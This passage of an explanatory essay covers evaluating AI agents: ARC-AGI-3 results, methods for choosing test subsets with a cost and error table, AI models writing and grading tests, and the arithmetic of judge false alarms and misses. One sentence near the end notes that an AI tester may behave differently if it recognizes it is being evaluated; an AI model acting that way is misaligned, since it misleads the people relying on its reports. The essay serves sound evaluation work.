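Progress since then has been even faster. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts AI models in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Humans can solve all of these environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50 percent when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In July, the foundation reported 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra with the standard software around the model, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

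None of the experiments on nexioms, crystals or formulas included models this recent, so their success rates are poor estimates of what the best models could do by late 2026. The mistakes they document, such as stopping early and defending a guess, are still worth checking for. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't rule them out, because a model can solve an environment without being able to describe its causal structure correctly. The difference between the two scores for GPT-6 Astra shows that a tester's ability can depend heavily on the software around the model.

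### Choosing which tests to run

Even a capable automated tester has to choose which tests to run, since a single task can take an agent a long time. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks from ten benchmarks. It uses published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark to compare each subset's results with those from the full set.

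The table shows the medians for 13 agents when each method chose 100 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Running all 500 cost about $225.

| How the method chose tasks | Error in the estimated success rate | Failures found | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 |
| Spread across categories | 1.8 points | 29 | $47 |
| Hardest first, according to an AI model | 25.8 points | 53 | $80 |

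Random selection does well because it is right on average, whatever the tasks are like. For an agent that fails a share $p$ of $N$ tasks, the typical error after $n$ randomly chosen ones is about

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

With the median failure rate of 27.2 percent, this gives an error of 3.2 percentage points, close to the 3.3 that Asgari and colleagues measured. The error is larger on small benchmarks. A fifth of CORE-Bench Hard is nine tasks, and the median error there was 9.3 points.

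The category method sorts tasks by features such as their source, their length and whether they mention an error message, then takes one from each category in turn. It gave the best estimates on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of competitive programming problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. One possible reason is that a category with two tasks initially counts as much as one with 50. A tester who knows little about the tasks is therefore safer choosing at random.

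Finding failures requires choosing different tasks. For the last row, Claude Sonnet 5 rated each task on five aspects of difficulty without seeing any agent's results, and the tasks it rated hardest revealed almost twice as many failures as random ones. But with 53 failures in 100 tasks, the estimated success rate would be 47 percent, when the true rate was typically about 73 percent. Across the ten benchmarks, all six methods based on difficulty were better than random selection at finding failures and worse at estimating the success rate. Rating all the tasks cost about $45, and the much older GPT-4o mini produced a similar overall pattern for less than a dollar.

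### When an AI model writes and marks the tests

Choosing tasks from an existing list can't reveal a problem that none of them would expose, but AI models can also write new tests. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system in which one language model designs tests for others. In response to a prompt, the model supplies an ability to test, a description, three tasks and the code that scores them. The system keeps accepted tests in an archive and lists them in later prompts so that new ones will differ. The prompt also includes a promise of a reward for tests that reveal surprising abilities or failures.

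This system tests abilities, while the automated search for influential features in *Biases in the Blind Spot* was closer to a behavioral audit. That kind of search might have helped the educators anticipate students looking for answers.

An AI tester may itself be opaque. It can only propose tests that its training makes likely, and if it resembles the model it is testing, both may have the same blind spots. If it searches for surprising failures, the failure rate it finds is also a poor guide to ordinary use, as with the difficult tasks in Asgari and colleagues' study.

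Marking creates a further problem when an AI model also judges the results. Suppose an agent fails 100 of 10,000 tests, and the judge catches 95 percent of the failures but also flags 2 percent of the good responses. It will flag

$$95 + 198 = 293$$

responses, only a third of which are real failures. A person can read all 293 and remove the false alarms. Checking what the judge missed is harder, because five failures remain among 9,707 unflagged responses. If the person reads 300 of these at random and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate among them could still be as high as 1 percent. That would be 97 missed failures, more than the judge found.

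Planting known faults is one way to measure what a tester misses, as Vohra and Ravikiran did in their audit. A developer could also try the tester on microworlds, where the correct diagram is known and can be compared with the tester's. But planted faults are limited to those somebody has already thought of, and an AI tester may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being evaluated.

A person can confirm a failure without trusting the tester that found it. If an AI model reports that a refund agent treats large requests in a second language differently, a person can check this by sending enough matched requests. A report that the agent has no such problems is much harder to check, because it depends on which inputs the tester tried and how it judged the responses. Verma and colleagues' program can support such a report with a proof, but only for agents that meet its assumptions.
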